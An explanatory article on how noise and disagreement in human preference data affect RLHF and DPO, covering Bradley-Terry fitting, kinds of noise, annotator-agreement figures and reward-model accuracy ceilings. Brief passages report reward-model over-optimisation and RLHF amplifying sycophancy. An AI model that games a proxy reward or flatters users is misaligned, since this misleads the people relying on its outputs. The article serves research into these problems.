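# How noise in human preference data limits RLHF and direct preference optimisation

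## How preference training works and what counts as noise

Preference training is a stage in building a language model that uses people's choices between responses as the training signal. The model first learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text, and developers then usually fine-tune it on example answers. After that, they show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more responses like the ones people chose. A preference pair consists of the prompt, the two responses and a label recording the choice. The person who makes the choice is called an annotator.

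Two methods turn preference pairs into a trained model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate model that scores responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model directly to the pairs, without a scoring model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses "RLHF" only for the two-stage method. Some writers also count DPO as a kind of RLHF, but the narrower usage avoids confusion.

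For mathematics and code, developers can train against an automatic check of the answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a stronger signal than subjective human judgement. No such check exists for whether an explanation is too long or a refusal too stiff, so developers have only human labels to rely on, and people often disagree about those labels, both with one another and with themselves.

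### One pair through RLHF

MultiPref, a public dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of responses, contains the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response lists factors to consider in 356 words. The other says in 53 words that the choice comes down to personal preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the pair as an example of disagreement about length. Suppose 60% of a large pool of annotators would pick the long response. The preference probability, p, is the chance that an annotator drawn at random from the pool prefers the first response, here the long one, so p is 0.6.

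The first stage of RLHF fits a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this for simulated robots and Atari games, with people choosing between video clips a second or two long. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Their roughly 40 contractors each ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are so strongly correlated that when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

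To get from scores to choices, both methods normally assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the preference probability depend only on the difference between two rewards:

$$p = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards give p = 0.5, and a wider gap moves p towards 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

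Fitting means choosing scores that make the observed labels likely. For each pair, with y_w the response the annotator chose and y_l the other one, the training procedure minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Each label for the long necklace answer raises its score and lowers the short answer's, and each label for the short answer does the reverse. With 60 labels one way and 40 the other, these effects balance where σ(gap) = 0.6, at a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Real datasets rarely have a hundred labels for one pair, so the balance depends on how the network generalises across many similar pairs.

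The second stage trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution π over responses to a prompt. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, π_ref, the model as it stood before preference training. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The goal is to maximise

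$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence. For each response the trained policy produces, the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy is calculated, and KL divergence is the average logarithm of these ratios. It is zero when the two policies are identical. A smaller beta weakens the penalty and allows larger changes. The penalty helps because the reward model is only accurate on responses resembling those it learned from, and an unconstrained policy will soon produce different ones.

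This objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the proof, which is short. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Some rearrangement turns the objective for a prompt into β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is largest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*. So the best policy takes the reference policy, multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/beta), and normalises.

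Suppose the reference policy assigns equal probability to the two answers in the necklace pair. Under this formula, with beta at 1, the gap of 0.41 makes the long answer 1.5 times as likely as the short one, which matches the 60/40 split among annotators. With beta at 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so a policy choosing between just these two would give the long answer 98% of the time. A small beta therefore turns a mild majority into near-unanimity. It amplifies errors in the estimated gap at the same rate, so with beta at 0.1, an error of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of 2.7.

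### The same pair through DPO

DPO begins from the solution and runs it backwards. If π\* is the best policy for some reward, then taking logarithms recovers that reward from the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is hopeless to compute, as it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Substituting into the reward-model loss leaves

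$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the reward replaced by beta times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity an implicit reward, hence their paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

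For the necklace pair, a label favouring the long answer raises its probability relative to the reference policy and lowers the short answer's. The step is larger the more the implicit reward currently favours the short answer. After many labels in a 60/40 ratio, the opposing updates cancel out when the implicit rewards differ by 0.41. At a beta of 0.1, that again means odds of 58 to 1, so the two methods agree by construction on this pair.

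PPO-based RLHF keeps four models in memory (the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward) and generates new responses throughout training. DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy, and in its standard form it learns from a fixed set of preference pairs.

### Why some randomness is information

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a split among annotators measures how much better one response is. A 60/40 split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, and a 95/5 split to a gap of 2.94, about seven times as large. If every annotator always picked the better response, both pairs would split 100/0, and the labels would no longer show which gap is larger. With unanimous labels, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so the final gap would depend on when training stops or how strongly the developers regularise the network, not on the strength of people's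 preferences.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, with unlimited comparisons, noise of the Bradley-Terry form determines the sizes of reward differences, whereas noiseless comparisons determine only the order of the rewards. The sizes matter because the optimal policy depends on exp(reward/beta), so two reward functions that rank every response identically can produce quite different policies.

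In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) generated labels by always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The resulting reward models were miscalibrated, and the team had to rescale them afterwards using labels that expressed degrees of confidence. They had also tried drawing labels at random in proportion to confidence, but found the results noisier. Random labels preserve information about the size of the gap between two responses' scores, but it takes many labels to recover it. Majority voting among annotators, which Zhang and colleagues describe as standard, discards this information by turning both 60/40 and 95/5 splits into 100/0.

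All of this depends on the Bradley-Terry formula being right. *Time will tell* (2018), an economics paper, points out that preferences can't be inferred from noisy choices without some assumption about the noise, and that a suitable assumption can support any conclusion about them. Christiano and colleagues used a different assumption from the standard Bradley-Terry one. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random however large the gap, since human error does not fade to zero on easy comparisons. The choice of noise model matters most for lopsided pairs. Under their assumption, no pair can split more sharply than 95/5, so a 95/5 split implies an unlimited gap instead of 2.94, while the gap implied by a 60/40 split only rises from 0.41 to 0.45.

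Bradley-Terry also restricts how preferences across pairs fit together. If response A beats B 60/40 and B beats C 60/40, the score gaps add, so A must beat C about 69/31. People's actual preferences may not follow this rule. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) therefore treat the preference probabilities as the basic content of the data and ask when any set of scores can reproduce them. They show that when no scores can, fitting still converges to the closest set of probabilities that Bradley-Terry allows, as measured by KL divergence averaged over the pairs in the dataset. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60/40. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the responses equal scores and predicts 50/50 for every pair, no matter how many labels are collected.

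### Four things that go by the name of noise

Researchers use "noise" for at least four different things, and the necklace pair could show a 60/40 split because of any of them.

Random mistakes, the most familiar kind of noise, happen when an annotator is tired, misreads a response or clicks the wrong button. They are usually modelled with a flip rate, e, which is the share of labels reversed at random, independently of the pair. The 10% of random answers in Christiano and colleagues' model amounts to a flip rate of 5%, because half of them are correct by chance. Flipping moves every split towards 50/50 but doesn't change which side has the majority, provided e is below one half. A flip rate of 10% turns a 95/5 split into 86/14 and shrinks the apparent reward gap from 2.94 to 1.82.

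Some theoretical work treats every minority label as a mistake. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) sets the true preference probability to 1 and attributes any departure from it to cognitive errors and social biases. This assumption makes the mathematics tractable, but for the necklace pair it would mean that 40 in 100 annotators were wrong about which explanation they preferred.

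Close calls can produce noise even when annotators make no mistakes. When two responses are about equally good, the same careful person may pick one today and the other next week. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) illustrates how much disagreement this alone can produce. In its experiment, 300,000 labels were drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, without human annotators, and 33.6% differed from what a noiseless comparison would have given. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the median annotator in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of model responses, gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar-prompt pairs they had rated. These conflicts are harder to interpret because they could be slips or close calls, and some of the changes may have been warranted, since the prompts were similar but not identical.

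Shared biases differ because they change p itself. When many annotators favour the same kind of response for a reason that has little to do with quality, their labels look exactly like a real preference. Length is the standard example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a result in which a language model following a rule to prefer longer responses reproduced about 57% of human labels, both in PRISM and in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models. However, calling this a bias requires a standard of quality other than the labels themselves, and some of the lean towards length was a real preference. The same paper cites work in which balancing the data for length more than doubled the failure rate on length-sensitive prompts, where annotators favour the longer response.

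*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a tendency among annotators to reward responses that endorse whatever stance the prompt signals. A dataset with equal numbers of prompts from each side of an argument still contains this bias, because annotators reward agreement whichever side the user takes. Quality control based on agreement between annotators does not help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can push many annotators the same way at once, and annotators who make the same errors still agree with one another.

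Annotators also differ from one another in lasting ways. Some always want the short answer, others always want the long one, and each is right about their own preference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as preference ambiguity, separately from label noise. Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements in MultiPref and a second dataset, HelpSteer2, into ten causes, and found that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of them. The sorting required judgement, and when three of the researchers labelled the same examples independently, they agreed only moderately (a kappa just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement). Finding a plausible cause for a disagreement also does not show that each annotator would vote the same way again. Still, neither annotator seems to have made an error on the necklace pair.

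When people differ in this way, averaging their labels decides whose preference counts. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that pooling labels determines which interpretations the learning system receives. A single reward score can't represent that one person prefers long responses and another prefers short ones.

One label per pair cannot show whether annotators are individually unsure or consistently disagree with each other. Suppose every annotator is torn between the long and short necklace answers and picks the long one with probability 0.6 each time. Two different annotators will then agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If instead 60% of annotators always pick the long answer and 40% always pick the short one, the agreement rate is still 52%. Only asking the same person twice distinguishes the two cases, because torn annotators repeat their answer 52% of the time and consistent ones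 always do. Few datasets are built to do that, so most reported disagreement mixes individual uncertainty with differences between annotators in unknown proportions.

### Three meanings of performance

"Performance" needs the same care, because a limit on one measure need not be a limit on another.

Accuracy on human labels is the share of held-out labels that a model predicts correctly. In cross-validation, Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72.4% of labels from annotators who had also contributed training labels, and 69.6% from annotators who had not. Disagreement between annotators caps this accuracy. For the necklace pair, the best strategy is to always predict "long", which is right 60% of the time. The label ceiling is the best attainable accuracy averaged over a whole set of pairs.

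Gold reward is a scoring function that experimenters treat as the truth so that they can add noise and measure its effect. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold reward, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the learned reward kept rising, but the gold reward peaked and then fell. This pattern is called over-optimisation, and testing a reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs does not show it directly.

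Researchers measure accuracy against gold reward as well as against human labels. A reward model that ranks the long necklace answer first scores 60% against human labels, but 100% against a gold reward that agrees with the majority. Even the second figure is a poor predictor of how well the policy will learn. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a reward model that ranks every response correctly, if the model gives the policy's likely responses nearly equal scores. The theorem concerns the speed of training, with simplified policies and exact gradients, and does not limit how good the policy can eventually become.

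Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a comparison model's. Ouyang and colleagues report that annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, so a policy can evidently improve a lot even when its reward model mispredicts more than a quarter of individual labels. But a win rate depends on the comparison model and the judge. When Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO and PPO, people preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time under one wording of its instructions and 47% under another, which would make PPO the winner.

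Human disagreement limits how accurately either method can predict labels, but it is much less clear that it limits the trained policy. No predictor can match more than 60% of the labels on the necklace pair, yet a policy trained on that pair can give the majority's choice 98% of the time. Conversely, a bias that everyone shares could raise label accuracy and make the policy worse. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same optimum if the data are unlimited and the networks can represent both the true reward and the best policy. In practice, labels are limited and noisy, and the two methods use them differently. RLHF trains a reward model on the labels and then applies it to new responses, while DPO fits the policy directly to the labelled pairs, so the same errors won't necessarily do the same damage in both.

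## How often people disagree about which response is better

Researchers usually measure disagreement by pairwise agreement (G), which is how often two independent annotators give the same label to the same pair. For one pair with preference probability p, G is p² + (1 − p)², and for a dataset it is the average over all pairs. If annotators come from one pool and must choose one response, G can't fall below 50%, the value it takes when every pair splits 50/50. Most measurements lie between 60% and 80%. A dataset would show 73% agreement if every pair split 84/16, but also if 46% of pairs were unanimous and the rest split 50/50. These cases imply different label ceilings, so the ceiling can't be calculated from average agreement alone.

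### Figures from 2020 to 2023

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers hired annotators to compare summaries of Reddit posts and judged some of the pairs themselves. Annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data. On pairs of summaries from a single 1.3-billion-parameter model, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (plus or minus 2 points) and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (plus or minus 4), so expertise did not remove the disagreement. The 77% figure may be higher partly because the researchers kept only annotators who agreed with them often enough during training.

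Agreement depended more on the difficulty of the comparison. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and about 80% on the easiest, which compared a model's summary with a human-written one. On pairs they had discussed, agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests that they often disagreed because one of them had missed something, although people also tend to defer to each other when they discuss a decision.

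Agreement on general prompts was similar. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data, and 77.3% among a second group from the same vendors who had not taken the screening test. An unscreened group can agree more than a screened one because agreement only measures whether people apply the same standard, and a crude standard, such as picking the longer answer, is easier to share than a subtle one.

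In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers found about 63% agreement between their own choices and crowdworkers' on 320 samples, which they called poor compared with the two OpenAI projects. They had picked crowdworkers for the quality of their writing, without filtering on agreement, and largely let them decide what counted as helpful. Crowdworkers were also judging replies to their own messages, so they knew better than any researcher what they had wanted. Agreement was this low even though the dataset excluded comparisons where the crowdworker marked the weakest preference available.

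This paper found 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, which means they disagreed on 37% of pairs. That is weak evidence of how often two crowdworkers would disagree, and it does not support the claim, for which writers sometimes cite the paper, that annotators disagree on 30 to 50% of pairs. The upper end of that range is implausible for any useful dataset. If two annotators from the same pool disagreed half the time when forced to choose, every pair would be a toss-up and a model would have no shared preference to learn.

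*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used a more controlled set-up. Six models answered 80 two-part questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, put human disagreement on MT-Bench at 19 to 37%. Much of that spread probably depends on whether ties count as a verdict. They describe the annotators as crowd workers, although the MT-Bench team considered them experts. They also count all the disagreement as noise, which is fair only if the minority vote is always wrong, and partly on this basis they state that 20 to 40% of the pairs used in training are noisy.

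### Datasets with several labels per pair

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so nobody can use them to measure how often annotators agree. MultiPref is an exception, with four labels on each of its 10,461 pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers, with 227 annotators in total.

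Zhang and colleagues found that annotators took opposite sides on about 39% of MultiPref pairs, even after setting aside splits where everyone's preference was slight. In HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, the figure was 24%. A single dissenter is enough for a pair to count, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier disagreement rates. When four annotators split 3–1, three of the six pairings of annotators disagree, and when they split 2–2, four do. If nobody had voted for a tie, divided votes on 39% of pairs would mean that any two annotators disagreed roughly 20 to 26% of the time, in line with the older studies. But in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, one annotator thought the first response was significantly better and another thought the second was significantly better.

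Ties complicate comparisons between studies. About 26% of MultiPref annotations are ties. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and outside annotators from the general public judged the same 209 pairs as better, same or worse. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group chose a tie and the other picked a winner. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs, and the researchers dropped the one who agreed least with the rest. Among the other five, 63% of disagreements were also between a tie and a winner.

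When both people in that study expressed a preference, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Kappa corrects for chance by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Quadratic-weighted kappa, a common variant for graded preferences, penalises strong opposing preferences much more than slight opposing ones.

Weighted kappa varies widely depending on how developers clean their data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.89 for 40,476 pairs, with three to five votes per pair from a pool of more than 6,400 annotators. Zhang and colleagues report 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer3 team recruited specialists for science, code and languages other than English, which may have raised agreement. But it also kept only the three closest votes on each pair, and discarded the pair if those three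 were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to +3. A kappa calculated after that step mostly reflects the filtering and is a poor measure of how often the original annotators disagreed.

Annotators often disagree even after screening. *HREF* (2024), an instruction-following benchmark, tested 50 candidate annotators on pairs with an obvious winner and kept 16. Their agreement, measured by comparing each annotator with the others on the same pair, still ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task. Agreement also depends on the question annotators are asked. Students working on *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed 70% of the time about which response was more helpful and 86% of the time about which was less harmful. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, agreement approached 80% on 300 pairs even with ties allowed.

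### Asking the same person twice

Few researchers have asked people to judge the same preference pairs twice, which would separate individual uncertainty from lasting differences of taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one response used personal information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they chose the same response 51 times (68%).

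That is low for people judging answers to their own questions. Ignoring ties, someone who picked one response with probability 0.8 each time would repeat their choice 68% of the time. If this level of consistency held generally, individual inconsistency could account for most of the disagreement between annotators in other studies, with less need to assume lasting differences of taste. It is far too early to conclude that, because the margin of error with 75 comparisons is about 11 points either way, and more if some of the ten people were much less consistent than others. The task was also unusual, and a switch from a preference to "about the same" counted as a change.

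Repeated ratings provide more evidence, though someone can rate two responses higher on one day than another and still prefer the same one. In PRISM, where ratings run from 0 to 100, some people rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines 44 such repeats with a gap of at least 15 points and an average gap of 35. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 involved content, such as greetings, on which people have no real opinion. Another 14 involved responses that people could reasonably see in two ways, such as a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model.

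Those 44 cases show how large a change can be, but the researchers selected them for inconsistency, so they can't be used to estimate how common changes are. In 20% of all 683 pairs of identical or very similar items that the same person had rated in PRISM, the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. The typical annotator's rate was more than half, so the people who rated many similar items must have been unusually consistent.

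The same researchers looked at PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 71% of ratings stayed within 15 points, but 17% moved by more than 30. The less consistent half of annotators also rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, so adding annotators does not simply average out the inconsistency. Removing that half changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

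### Whether stated strength predicts agreement

Many datasets ask annotators how strongly they prefer a response, and some training methods use the answers. This makes sense only if people repeat strong preferences more reliably than slight ones. In the three-day retest, people repeated 74% of their 46 strong preferences and 59% of their 29 slight ones, but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be chance. The OpenAI summarisation team had better reason to trust annotators' confidence. For each annotator, it set a confidence level above which it expected labels to match the researchers' choices 80% of the time, compared with about 73% for all labels.

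Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a larger test on HelpSteer3. They hid one annotator's vote on each pair and kept the case only if the remaining annotators all favoured the same response. They then averaged how strongly those annotators said they preferred it, and checked whether the hidden vote agreed. Among 7,165 hidden votes, the hidden vote agreed 96.35% of the time when average strength was low (1 to 1.5 out of 3), and 100% of the time when it was higher. The gap is 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.0 to 4.3. A larger portion of the data, with 57,566 hidden votes, gave a gap of 4.2 points.

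However, HelpSteer3's filter guarantees the 100% figure. The scale has no zero, so even the mildest opposing votes, −1 and +1, are two points apart. If either side had voted more strongly, the three votes would have spanned more than two points and the developers would have discarded the pair. Dissent can therefore remain in the data only where all three votes are slight, and those pairs are always in the low-strength group. The numbers fit this explanation. A 3.65% dissent rate among the 3,236 low-strength votes comes to about 118 dissenting votes across 2,467 pairs, or roughly one pair in 21. In the unfiltered HelpSteer2 data, annotators took opposite sides on about one pair in four.

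Khorasani and colleagues warn that the 100% figures hold only where the remaining annotators agree, and do not imply universal agreement. But the filter creates a more serious problem, because the gap had to be positive as long as any dissent survived. The audit is therefore poor evidence about how well stated strength predicts agreement in raw labels. A convincing version would use every vote the developers collected, including the ones they discarded.

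### What people disagree about

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data (an ambiguous text, for example), the task (unclear instructions or a confusing interface) and the annotators (their preferences, backgrounds and mistakes). Some of this variation is systematic, so a model can in principle learn it, and some is random. The sources also interact. For example, an ambiguous prompt may divide annotators by background.

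The table shows the share of disagreements involving each of Zhang and colleagues' ten causes. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
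| Errors | How much a mistake matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal against refusal | How to decline a request | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether safety concerns justify declining | 16% | 0% |
| Compliance against refusal | Whether to help at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should attempt the task | 4% | 4% |

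Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. This complicates the usual account of length bias, in which annotators share a preference for long answers. Annotators may prefer long answers on average and still disagree about length more than about anything else.

Errors played a part in only 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. If those shares are right, more careful annotators would still disagree about most of the same pairs. The OpenAI researchers reached 95% agreement after discussion, but they were comparing summaries, which can be checked against the original post. Annotators can't check in the same way whether a recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" is charming, so discussion could at most give them a common rule for deciding. Clearer instructions might also give them common rules for length and format, but would replace their tastes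 with the developer's.

### Estimated shares of noisy labels

Most datasets lack repeated labels, so researchers sometimes estimate the label noise with software. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the tool Cleanlab to five public datasets, including HH-RLHF (the public release of Anthropic's 2022 data) and SHP (drawn from online forums).

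| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and a language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | Humans | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Cleanlab requires a classifier that predicts each sample's label, ideally one that wasn't trained on that sample. For each label, it computes the classifier's average confidence in that label across the samples that carry it. It flags a sample when the classifier's confidence in a different label exceeds that label's average. A flag means that the classifier's prediction differs from the annotator's label, and either could be wrong. A weak classifier may flag good labels, and one that has learned the majority's preferences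 may flag honest minority votes, such as a vote for the short necklace answer. If most annotators share a bias, the classifier will probably learn it too and leave the biased labels unflagged.

The type of label probably explains much of the contrast between HelpSteer and HH-RLHF. Pan and colleagues train on single responses, each with a score or label. This suits HelpSteer, whose annotators scored each response separately, but HH-RLHF contains only choices between two responses. Its 321,600 samples are about twice the 162,000 or so comparisons that Anthropic collected, which suggests that the analysis split each pair into one "chosen" and one "rejected" response. A response can be the better of one pair and the worse of another, so a classifier given each response without its alternative would often contradict the labels even if every annotator had chosen perfectly. It is probably a coincidence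 that the 39% is close to Anthropic's 37% disagreement between researchers and crowdworkers, because the two numbers measure very different things.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored both responses in each pair with an existing reward model and counted how often the chosen response scored higher. In HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, among others, it did so in only 70 to 80% of pairs. This makes 20 to 30% of HelpSteer's labels look suspect, compared with under 4% by Cleanlab. The reward-model test counts a pair as misordered however small the difference in scores, whereas Cleanlab applies a confidence threshold. A second reward model gave broadly similar results, but two models trained on similar human preferences can make the same mistakes. Neither the reward-model test nor Cleanlab can show that a label is wrong, which requires asking more people about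 the same pair, or asking the same person again.

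## Estimating the highest accuracy a reward model can reach

On a pair with preference probability p, a model that predicts the majority's choice is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). The label ceiling, A, is the average of this number over every pair in a dataset, just as pairwise agreement, G, averages the agreement rate:

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p,\,1-p)\big], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big]$$

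If developers knew the highest accuracy a reward model can reach, they could tell whether one that predicts 70% of labels correctly could still improve. They can't observe this maximum, because p describes a whole pool of annotators and most pairs get a single vote. Researchers often use agreement between annotators as a substitute, but agreement only gives a range for the maximum.

### What agreement implies about the ceiling

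Let m be the larger of p and 1 − p, so that m runs from 0.5 to 1. On a single pair, m exceeds the agreement rate by (1 − m)(2m − 1), which is never negative, so A is at least G. The upper limit follows from the fact that twice the agreement rate minus one equals (2m − 1)². An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so 2G − 1 is at least (2A − 1)². Rearranging gives

$$G \;\le\; A \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2G-1}}{2}$$

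Datasets with the same annotator agreement, G, can have different accuracy ceilings. If every pair splits 80/20, G is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and the ceiling is 0.80, the highest possible for that G. If annotators are unanimous on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%, G is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, which is also 0.68. But a perfect model is right on all of the unanimous pairs and only half of the rest, so the ceiling is 0.68, 12 points lower than in the first case.

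In the first dataset, a model can predict people's labels better than another person can, even with no evaluation errors and no test labels leaked into training. Two annotators disagree on an 80/20 pair whenever exactly one of them chooses the minority label. The model always predicts the majority label, so it disagrees with an annotator only when that annotator chooses the minority label.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed by simulation that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on a single variable, and a logistic regression learned from 1,000 of their labels. Over 100 runs, kappa averaged about 0.35 between the model and the annotators and 0.16 between the two annotators. Both labels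 were equally common, so those values correspond to about 67.5% and 58% raw agreement. The formula puts the ceiling at no more than 70% when agreement is 58%, so the model came close to the maximum. The model's agreement with the annotators often remained higher than their agreement with each other when they applied different thresholds, but it could be lower when the researchers hid a variable that the annotators were using. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier survey that found 20 real systems scoring above human agreement.

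Researchers still treat agreement between annotators as a limit on accuracy. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, asked 16 experts to compare long research reports, with at least three votes per pair. They call the experts' 71.4% pairwise agreement a "practical upper bound" and compare it with their model's 65.68% accuracy. But at that level of agreement, the maximum accuracy for predicting a new expert's vote could be as high as 82.7%.

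The test labels are also majority votes, which are easier to predict than single votes because one stray vote often changes nothing. If a single voter picks the more popular response with probability m, a majority of three picks it with probability 3m² − 2m³. At 71.4% agreement, the ceiling for predicting a majority of three is between 71.4% (if voters are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair) and 92% (if they split about 83/17 on every pair). The model could be anywhere from 6 to 26 points below the ceiling.

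The label ceiling also assumes that the model isn't told whose vote it is predicting. If the 60/40 split on the necklace pair reflects lasting tastes, a model given each annotator's tastes could predict every vote, but identifying the annotators would not help if each of them is torn. People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their choices 68% of the time, so even a model tailored to them could predict at most about 80% of their votes, ignoring ties and sampling error. The researchers responded by testing models only on pairs that people had marked "much better". This probably raises the ceiling, but it leaves out the close calls, so accuracy on these pairs overstates how well a model would do on the full dataset.

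### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes per pair

The Bayes error is the lowest possible error rate in classification. For preference pairs, it equals 1 − A. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimate it by averaging the smaller of p and 1 − p over all items, which requires neither a model nor the items. If the values of p are exact, the estimate is right on average, and with 10,000 pairs it is within 0.7 percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time.

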